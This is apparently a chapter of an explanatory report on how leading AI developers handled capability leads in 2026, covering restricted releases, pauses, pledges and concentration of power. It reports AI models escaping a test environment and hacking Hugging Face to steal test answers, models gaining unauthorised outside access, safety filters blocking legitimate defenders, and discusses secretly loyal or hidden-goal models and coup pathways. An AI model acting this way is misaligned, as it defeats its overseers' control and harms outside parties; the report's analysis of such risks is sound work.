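In some race models, a developer with a long enough lead takes every precaution. Real companies have had a few chances to use a lead this way. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. By August, two students at Brown University had published a copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing, and OpenAI released the full version in November.

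Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but held off releasing it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one when it launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. The cases from 2026 involve much more dangerous abilities and companies that would lose much more by waiting.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

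On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not sell to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

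Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to open-source software groups. It also gave up whatever it could have earned by selling the model more widely, a sum nobody outside the company knows.

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it. For exploitation, it combines about fifteen benchmarks and finds Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead of the same trend. So Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival was probably closer to four months than seven, although both estimates are rough.

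The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, but curl is heavily checked software, and its maintainers had already used other AI tools on it.

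Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone on June 9, nine weeks after the restricted release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. When these safeguards are triggered, a weaker model answers instead. Fortune (2026) reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions never needed the weaker model. Anthropic admitted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first.

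This release was consistent with Anthropic's position in April, when it ruled out a general release of Mythos Preview itself but said it hoped to release models of that class once it had better safeguards. The release came surprisingly soon, and outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were ready after nine weeks or whether competition rushed it.

The US government then required Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and a related, more restricted model, Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

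OpenAI had not held back GPT-5.5 in April, and no cyber catastrophe followed. By September, however, it was acting much as Anthropic had. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release its new model, Astra, broadly but at first limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers. Caution may have spread from one developer to the other, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model predicts. But OpenAI was also under government pressure by then, and its own models had just caused a serious incident.

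### OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, left a closed test environment. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing, Nolan reported. The models also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune (2026).

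OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then gradually resumed this work under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, a phase of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold as of August 18, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

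A second reason for slowing down was that OpenAI had concluded on August 7 that the Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for hacking, the highest in the company's safety framework.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" but gave few figures. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The two-week pause was short even compared with the gap between the top four companies, which was about three months of progress in May. Holding back the largest run may have slowed OpenAI much more, but the company didn't say how long it would do so.

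No other leading developer announced a similar pause. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, because they had an internet connection they weren't supposed to have.

OpenAI released Astra soon afterwards. That weekend, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Two days later, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, but believed it was trying its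 best.

The pause shows that a leading developer will stop some training when something goes visibly wrong. It is weaker evidence that a leader will use spare time to prevent accidents. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run in which models used tools, and a more careful company might already have had the controls it added afterwards. An outsider also caught the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

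### The weaknesses in cryptography

Developers can also use a lead to keep a discovery secret while others prepare for it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two new attacks on cryptographic methods, the mathematics that keeps online data private. One was on HAWK, a method for digital signatures, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

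The companies handled later discoveries very differently from earlier ones. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. Anthropic said it would not publish its methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. Both companies were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

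The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The two statements could both be true if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit quickly, but outsiders cannot check.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies held back what they had learned but appear to be continuing the research. In a joint statement, they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

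The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser took a similar view of research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes a slowdown, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The case supports this, because if two companies found weaknesses separately within months, a third can probably do the same.

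The two companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to newer cryptography, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Many banks and hospitals will probably take longer, because they have less expertise and don't know exactly what the companies found. If open-weight models are six to eight months behind in this kind of mathematics too, there is time to warn people, but not everyone will finish switching before those models catch up.

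### Promises to stop

OpenAI and Anthropic made promises about how they would act in a race, years before they were this closely matched. The table lists the main promises and how they changed.

| Date | Document | What the company promised |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | To stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and help it |
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | To pause training if a model's abilities outrun the required safety measures |
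| October 2024 | Second version of Anthropic's policy | The same, but it might lower its requirements if a rival reached the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework | Safeguards for each level of danger, which it might adjust if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| February 2026 | Third version of Anthropic's policy | To delay development if Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant |

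OpenAI's charter is the most generous of these. It says a typical condition for OpenAI to join a rival project would be that the rival has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a race model, a company that meant this would have almost no enmity towards a careful rival, and so little reason to cut corners on safety. But OpenAI decides which rivals are careful enough and how close they are to success. It hasn't stopped competing with any of them, even though its leaders were talking about the arrival of AGI by September 2026.

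Anthropic's first policy was easier to check because it tied specific safety measures to levels of danger, but it allowed looser rules in an emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it risked catastrophe. The 2026 revision dropped the general promise to pause even if other developers did not. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

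This turns the abstention argument from the race models into company policy, and it makes the promise weakest when competition is closest. A company whose rivals are a few months behind can nearly always say that its lead is too small to justify a delay. The new wording fits the single-leader claim in one respect, because Anthropic accepts that being ahead gives it a greater duty to slow down, but no outside body decides whether it is far enough ahead.

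In return, Anthropic promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, with outside review in some cases. According to Axios, OpenAI is also rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023.

### What outsiders can check

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports. In May, it judged that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about how much AI was speeding up the company's research (METR 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample size and question wording made it poor evidence.

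Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and that AI was responsible for most of the increase, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

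METR said in November that the August report had understated the acceleration. The two estimates measure slightly different things. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared the models' recent progress with their past progress. METR also had data from models that finished training after August. Anthropic may therefore have been too cautious without misleading anyone. Still, both reviews found the company's account of its acceleration inadequate.

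The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told prospective investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

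Anthropic removed many of METR's most informative findings before publication. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. Publishing exactly what was speeding up its research would probably shorten Anthropic's lead and add to the danger METR had warned about, but without those details the public can't check METR's reasoning.

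Anthropic discloses a good deal that it could have kept private. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August document contained alarming information the company "did not have to disclose". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a full technical report after the July incident, but that its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions during the investigation.

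Because companies choose what to reveal, the public record probably makes them look more careful than they are. Anthropic announced that it was holding back Mythos Preview, but a company that rushed out a dangerous model without adequate testing would have no reason to say so. The July incident became public after another company had detected it and gone to the police. The main cases also come from two companies in a single year, so they can't reliably show how often leading developers behave well, and nobody knows what OpenAI or a Chinese developer would have done if it had built a model like Mythos Preview first.

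### Calls for a joint slowdown

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's position in *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems. Favaro and Clark warned that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors, and that small faults in today's models might grow with each generation until people lost control.

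They thought slowing AI development would probably be good, but worried that a slowdown could let "the least cautious actors" catch up. They expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other leading developers did the same and each could verify that the others had stopped. An agreement would have to cover several countries and specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. They wrote that if one company stopped alone, the main result would be that another company took the lead.

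Favaro and Clark also wrote that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. There is evidence that inspectors could find the largest data centres, but they couldn't tell what the chips were doing just by seeing the building. A data centre that serves customers during the day could train a forbidden model at night. Anthropic said it would help to develop ways of checking, and pointed to past arms control treaties as proof that this is possible in principle, though the necessary trust took decades to build.

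"Pacing the Frontier", the petition from more than 1,200 AI company employees, followed on July 28. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. They wanted help developing tools to slow AI down, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

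Amodei went further on September 12 and called on the industry to slow its work so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already ruled out a pause, saying China wouldn't join one.

METR was examining Anthropic during those same weeks and found no sign that progress was slowing. Continuing at that pace isn't hypocritical if Anthropic believes, as Favaro and Clark wrote, that a lone slowdown would be useless. But the company's willingness to stop has never been tested, because nobody has met its conditions for stopping.

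Sceptics suspect a commercial motive. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a personal blog post, points out that a pause would be convenient for a company with billions of dollars in revenue, because the money would keep coming in while its competitors stood still. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and warning that a product may soon be able to build its own successor also advertises the product. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw some marketing in the essay but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

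The commercial explanation is incomplete, because a joint pause would protect the leaders' current sales but also stop them from developing the better models that investors were paying for. Companies' lobbying is probably a better test of their sincerity than their essays. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Responding to a related criticism, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company was working on a formal policy for reporting serious incidents, which no law yet required it to have. It is hard to trust a company that wants others to verify a pause but resists being audited itself.

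The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, doubts that motives matter much, because it thinks no global pause could work. It argues that governments have strong reasons to cheat and would not open their most advanced computing to foreign inspectors. It adds that Anthropic, by stressing the dangers of AI, encourages the United States to treat the technology as a weapon in its competition with China.

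### Whether competitors may agree to stop

Even if the leading American companies trusted one another, a pause agreement might be illegal. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. US courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, classically agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, in form, a promise by competitors not to develop or sell new products.

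The risk depends on the design. Felstead applies the law to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone finds a way to make them safe.

If each company decides on its own to stop, there is no agreement and little legal danger. A formal contract to pause together carries the most legal danger. Felstead considers it easier to defend an arrangement in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, but even then one company's failed test would stop another's product. The commitments, notifications, inspections and penalties that would make a pause hold are also the evidence a prosecutor would use to prove that the companies had an agreement.

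A safety defence might not work either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might treat catastrophic risks from AI differently, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits from states even if the federal government chose not to sue.

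OpenAI decided on its two-week pause alone, so the pause raised little antitrust risk. Amodei's September call probably carries little risk too, as long as each company that supported it decides for itself how much to slow down. Antitrust law therefore lets companies slow down independently, which Anthropic considers nearly useless, but may forbid the coordinated slowdown that Anthropic says it would join.

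The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the problem by explaining when they would weigh a safety agreement on its merits. They have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead thinks a law would be cleaner. If Congress required developers to stop when a model reached a specified level of danger, companies that obeyed would not be conspiring with one another. Felstead doesn't expect Congress to pass such a law soon, and opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

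## The risks of one dominant developer and the case for wider access

No AI developer has yet been years ahead of all the others, so nobody has seen what one would do with such a lead. Researchers instead ask what a dominant developer could do, who could stop it, and which steps would have to succeed along the way. These threat analyses cover how the winner uses its power, which most race models leave out, but they seldom produce reliable probabilities.

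The question split the AI industry in the summer of 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, wrote that Dario Amodei of Anthropic considers the most advanced AI too powerful to distribute, while Sacks and his allies consider it "too powerful to centralize". Amodei's own account of his view, also reported in Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, is milder. He expects AI to concentrate economic power because training and running it take so much compute, but he thinks this is very different from expecting only one or a few companies to survive.

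### The case for one leader

One developer is easier to watch than twenty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten companies, because hardly anyone else could afford the training runs. If there were only one company, inspectors could study its systems thoroughly. If they made it delay a dangerous model, no competitor would release a similar one soon after.

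A long lead also gives a developer time to test. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and that developers can add only after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer whose rival is one month behind would lose its lead by doing this work, while a developer two years ahead would still lead by eighteen months. Bostrom adds that a safe AI might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, which only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept.

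The leader can also use its models to strengthen other people's defences before attackers have anything similar. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and software companies had nine weeks to repair flaws before Anthropic released a comparable model to everyone. A developer with a lead of several years could do the same for each new ability and give defenders much longer to prepare.

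These advantages matter most where attacking is cheaper than defending. In Bostrom's example, engineering a microbe that devastates the natural environment becomes cheap, while protecting against it remains prohibitively expensive. The more people who can make the microbe, the more likely someone will release it by accident, for blackmail or in a war. If advanced AI leads to even one technology like that, keeping it in few hands could save many lives.

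### How a small group could seize power

Anyone who wants to take over a country today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and coups often fail because these people refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI able to do these jobs would remove this check. They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could then seize power, including in an established democracy.

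| Pathway | How it would work | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person | Rules for how governments may use AI; several independent suppliers for critical systems |
| Secret loyalty | Someone at an AI developer trains models to serve that person secretly, and the models pass security tests and act once the armed forces depend on them | Audits that look for hidden loyalties; strong security inside the company |
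| Exclusive access | A few people keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion | Sharing the most capable models with several independent bodies; closer government oversight |

Secret loyalties are particularly worrying because AI now does much of the work of building its successors. A model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to its successors, so whoever planted it might need to tamper with only one model.

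A single dominant developer makes two of these safeguards much weaker. The armed forces can't buy from several suppliers if there is only one, and few people outside the company would have the skill to find a loyalty hidden in its models. The developer also has less reason to sell its best models, since no rival will win the customers it turns away.

However, having several developers would not prevent every coup. A president who already controlled the armed forces could demand obedient AI from any company willing to supply it. The scenario also assumes that armed forces will hand over weapons to AI systems with few people left in charge, which would take years and be hard to hide. That delay would give legislators time to object, but only to coups that involve soldiers. A group with exclusive access to much better hacking and persuasion could gain great influence before AI replaced any soldiers.

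### Mistakes that nobody outside can catch

A developer without competitors would also have fewer people checking its work. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's mistakes. In July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion. In Conger's *Autonomous Threat*, Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, said that OpenAI did not seem to have built an adequate test environment and questioned whether the test was worth the risk.

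Bostrom argues that outsiders may help more with safety than with performance. A developer that overestimates what its AI can do soon finds out, because the AI fails, but one that overestimates how safe its AI is may not find out until there is an accident. Outsiders are less likely to share the developer's optimism, so their views are most useful on safety, where evidence of a mistake is slower to appear.

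The leading company may be especially prone to this mistake, because worrying less about danger is one way to get ahead. Suppose five developers estimate a risk that is really 20%, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 5% and 35%. The lowest of the five will be 10% on average. If the least worried developer moves fastest, the leader will, on average, think the risk is half its true size. Money, talent and luck also help decide who leads, so the real bias is probably smaller.

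Inspectors could replace some of the scrutiny that rivals provide. METR provided such scrutiny in its 2026 review of Anthropic, but only because Anthropic let it in, and a monopolist could more easily refuse. A law requiring access would help if the government remained willing to enforce it against a company it had come to depend on.

### When someone steals the leader's model

One company can keep AI to itself only if nobody steals it. RAND describes a model's weights as the core of its abilities, the product of everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and compute. A thief who copies the weights gets most of the benefit of that spending without paying for it, and can run the model without safeguards.

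RAND also defined five levels of security for protecting weights. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached level three, which would probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Stopping a hostile state takes level four or five. OpenAI and Anthropic are now at level three or slightly below, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report based on two people familiar with security assessments. Anthropic replied that defending against states would take more investment and the government's help. If the ratings are right, security has improved since 2024, but not enough to protect the models from foreign governments, which now want them much more.

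Even a small yearly risk of theft adds up, because the weights must stay secret for as long as the model is dangerous. If thieves had a 10% chance of success each year, the chance that they would succeed at least once in ten years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

The 10% is only an illustration, and no reliable estimate exists.

Who gains access after a theft depends on who steals the weights. A foreign intelligence service would probably keep them for its own government, leaving two powers in competition. A criminal or activist who published them would give the model to everyone with enough chips to run it. That could be worse than a gradual spread, because defenders who had never had access to a comparable model would get no warning.

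Rivals can also copy a model without stealing its weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA warned that six China-based companies had used distillation on an industrial scale to copy abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A leader could prevent this by not selling its best models, but that would move it towards the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

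Training methods can also be stolen. According to a later RAND report, they are harder to protect than model weights because knowledge of them is spread across an organisation, although companies can still make theft much less likely.

### One Western project or several

Some people want Western governments to bring all AGI development into one project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine how this would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

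A single project would end the race between Western companies, though Hadshar and Davidson think the safety gain might be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation might have restrained the separate companies anyway. Competition can also improve safety, for example when companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

Pooling Western chips might give the United States a longer lead over China, which would let it slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by pooling its own chips or by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. A large government project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it hard to pause later.

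It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It could get the government's best protection and would have fewer systems to defend, but it would be a more valuable target. If three projects each faced an independent 10% yearly risk of theft, the chance of a theft from at least one would be 27% a year, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were below that. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be better at keeping out ordinary criminals, but not necessarily China, which would try much harder.

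The clearest effect is on power. The project would have no Western competitor, people outside it would probably get less access to advanced AI, and its managers would work closely with the US government. Its founders could limit its power, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and a project with enormous power might ignore them.

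Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on their belief that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% could accept their analysis of power and still prefer one project, if it would be slower and more careful. Hadshar and Davidson also think the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

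Their analysis covers a project set up by governments. A private company that became dominant by outcompeting its rivals might be less closely tied to the state, which would leave one more independent centre of power, but nobody would have designed checks on it in advance.

### Open weights and their costs

The argument over wider access became urgent in July 2026, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed Nvidia's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI had also signed by July 27, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

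The signatories argue that open weights let outsiders study a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can be hacked or fail in ways that nobody outside the company notices, and if everyone relies on a few of them, each is a single point of failure. Open models also make it harder for a company to overcharge customers or lock them in.

Governments are already worried about depending on a few American companies. After the United States briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, Britain began to assess how losing access to such models would affect it, Kahn reported. An open-weight model that British companies had already downloaded would keep working even if the United States restricted foreign access.

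The signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. The July break-in, described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is good evidence for this. The company's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The models' safety filters blocked these requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials private. With AI, the analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

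Closed developers could fix this problem by placing fewer restrictions on verified defenders, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done for selected organisations. But a small company under attack at night may not be on any developer's list of verified defenders.

The strongest argument against open release is that nobody can undo it, and the letter itself acknowledges that developers can't control weights once they are released. Supporters often compare open models to open-source software, in which many people look for flaws and everyone benefits from the repairs. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* similarly argues that open models help people find and repair flaws faster. The comparison works well for software flaws that models help to find, but poorly for dangerous abilities in the model itself, because someone who wants to misuse the model won't install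 the safer version.

In a July 27 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei denied ever wanting to ban open weights and called harmless open models a public good. He disputed the letter's suggestion that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable enough model, he argued, might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, whereas vaccinating a population takes years even in the best case. If he is right, giving both sides the same model would favour the attacker. The trial with laboratory novices found no significant benefit from mid-2025 models, so this remains a fear about future models, but releasing those models to test it could cause great harm.

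Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. But they are closer on testing than they may appear. Amodei wants compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* also calls for equal treatment, while noting that some of the most disturbing recent incidents involved closed models. Even if the tests are the same, it would be reasonable to demand more evidence before an open release, because a company can withdraw a closed model if testers missed something, but not an open one.

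### What openness does to power

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, argued in 2015 that if everyone had powerful AI, no small group could dominate the rest. Bostrom agrees that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he thinks it also makes the race closer, so a leader can no longer pause to add safeguards. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom also does not expect many AIs to keep each other in check. If developers all build on the same published code, their models may share a flaw and fail together. The models might also cooperate against people's interests. He compares people's position to that of extinct human species, which gained little protection from competition among modern humans.

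Openness may not equalise power much either. If everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most chips is ahead, and five companies hold most of the world's AI compute. Amodei makes the same point about open models, which still need compute to train and run. Cheaper chips would let more people use a published model, but they would also let the largest owners run far more copies of it.

Bostrom's answer therefore depends on what a developer publishes. He considers openness about safety methods clearly good, and openness about goals and plans generally welcome because it builds trust. Publishing code and scientific methods is more dangerous close to the arrival of advanced AI than long before it. A developer could publish openly at first and stop later, in which case its early openness might not prevent a monopoly. He thinks openness makes an existential catastrophe more likely by making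 the race between developers closer, but less likely by letting outside researchers help. People who care mainly about those alive today may weigh these effects differently, since faster progress could bring cures in time to save them.

### Between a monopoly and open release

Governments could allow several leading developers and regulate them all. Belfield proposes risk assessments before large training runs, stronger security, reports from data centres and independent tests before release. Companies that refused would not get the chips they needed. To stop any company from getting too far ahead, Forethought suggests making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, those models would be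 about ten months behind.

An arrangement in which rivals can buy older weights reduces the danger of a monopoly and limits how far companies can cut corners. But it does not end the race with other countries, and it leaves several sets of weights to protect from theft, including those the rivals bought.

A public or international project would address the race between companies. Belfield describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, and argues that it would be more legitimate and less prone to misuse than a project run by one company or one state. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for such a project. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, Hadshar discussed Intelsat, the organisation through which countries jointly owned communications satellites from the 1960s, as a possible model. On this model, countries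 would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure and divide the votes among members.

Shared control of a single project would make it harder for one company or president to seize power, if the other members could actually block decisions. But a thief would need to break into only one project, and an error there would affect every member. China might also see an American-led project as a threat. The project would keep its monopoly only while training the best models remained too expensive for anyone else. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms, or in training across many small sites, would weaken the case for such a project.

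The case for delayed release assumes that dangerous abilities will spread and that society can use the time before then to adapt. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available. Toner argues that trying to restrict a given ability permanently would become steadily more invasive as training got cheaper. She compares this to trying to control nuclear weapons if bombs needed less and less uranium. Because soil contains traces of uranium, inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with enough land.

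The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although bombs are easier to control because they depend on enriched uranium. Toner's suggestions for the buffer include training the operators of power grids and hospitals, putting better defences into common software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing to make vaccines quickly. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back model weights and testing early for dangerous abilities.

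*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends the same general approach, partly because restricting AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also explores options between fully open and fully closed release.

How useful a buffer is depends on how long defenders need. The current lag of six to eight months between closed and open-weight models is long enough to fix a flaw in a browser, but Anthropic and OpenAI alone need until the first half of 2027 to replace their cryptography, and a vaccine programme could take years. If no company published weights and nobody stole any, small groups would have to wait years for training costs to fall far enough, but a well-funded rival might catch up in only months.

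Toner doesn't claim that buffers would be enough if AI advanced very quickly or several threats arrived at once. Buffers also don't protect against a leading developer that misuses its own models. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI that escapes human control.

### Which assumptions people can test

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible and where to intervene, but a detailed story often seems more likely than it is. If a coup required five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. But many other sequences may lead to the same result, so a low probability for one story is weak evidence that the total risk is low.

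Governments could test some of the steps now. They could hire skilled attackers to try to steal a model's weights, then publish how far the attackers got without revealing the method. They could also measure how many organisations install patches before open models catch up, which would show whether defenders use the time a buffer gives them.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic tested whether auditors can find something like a secret loyalty. It trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, failed. The result is encouraging for audits, but it suggests that outsiders who can study a closed model only as customers may miss a hidden goal. A powerful insider would also presumably try harder to hide one than researchers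 running an exercise.

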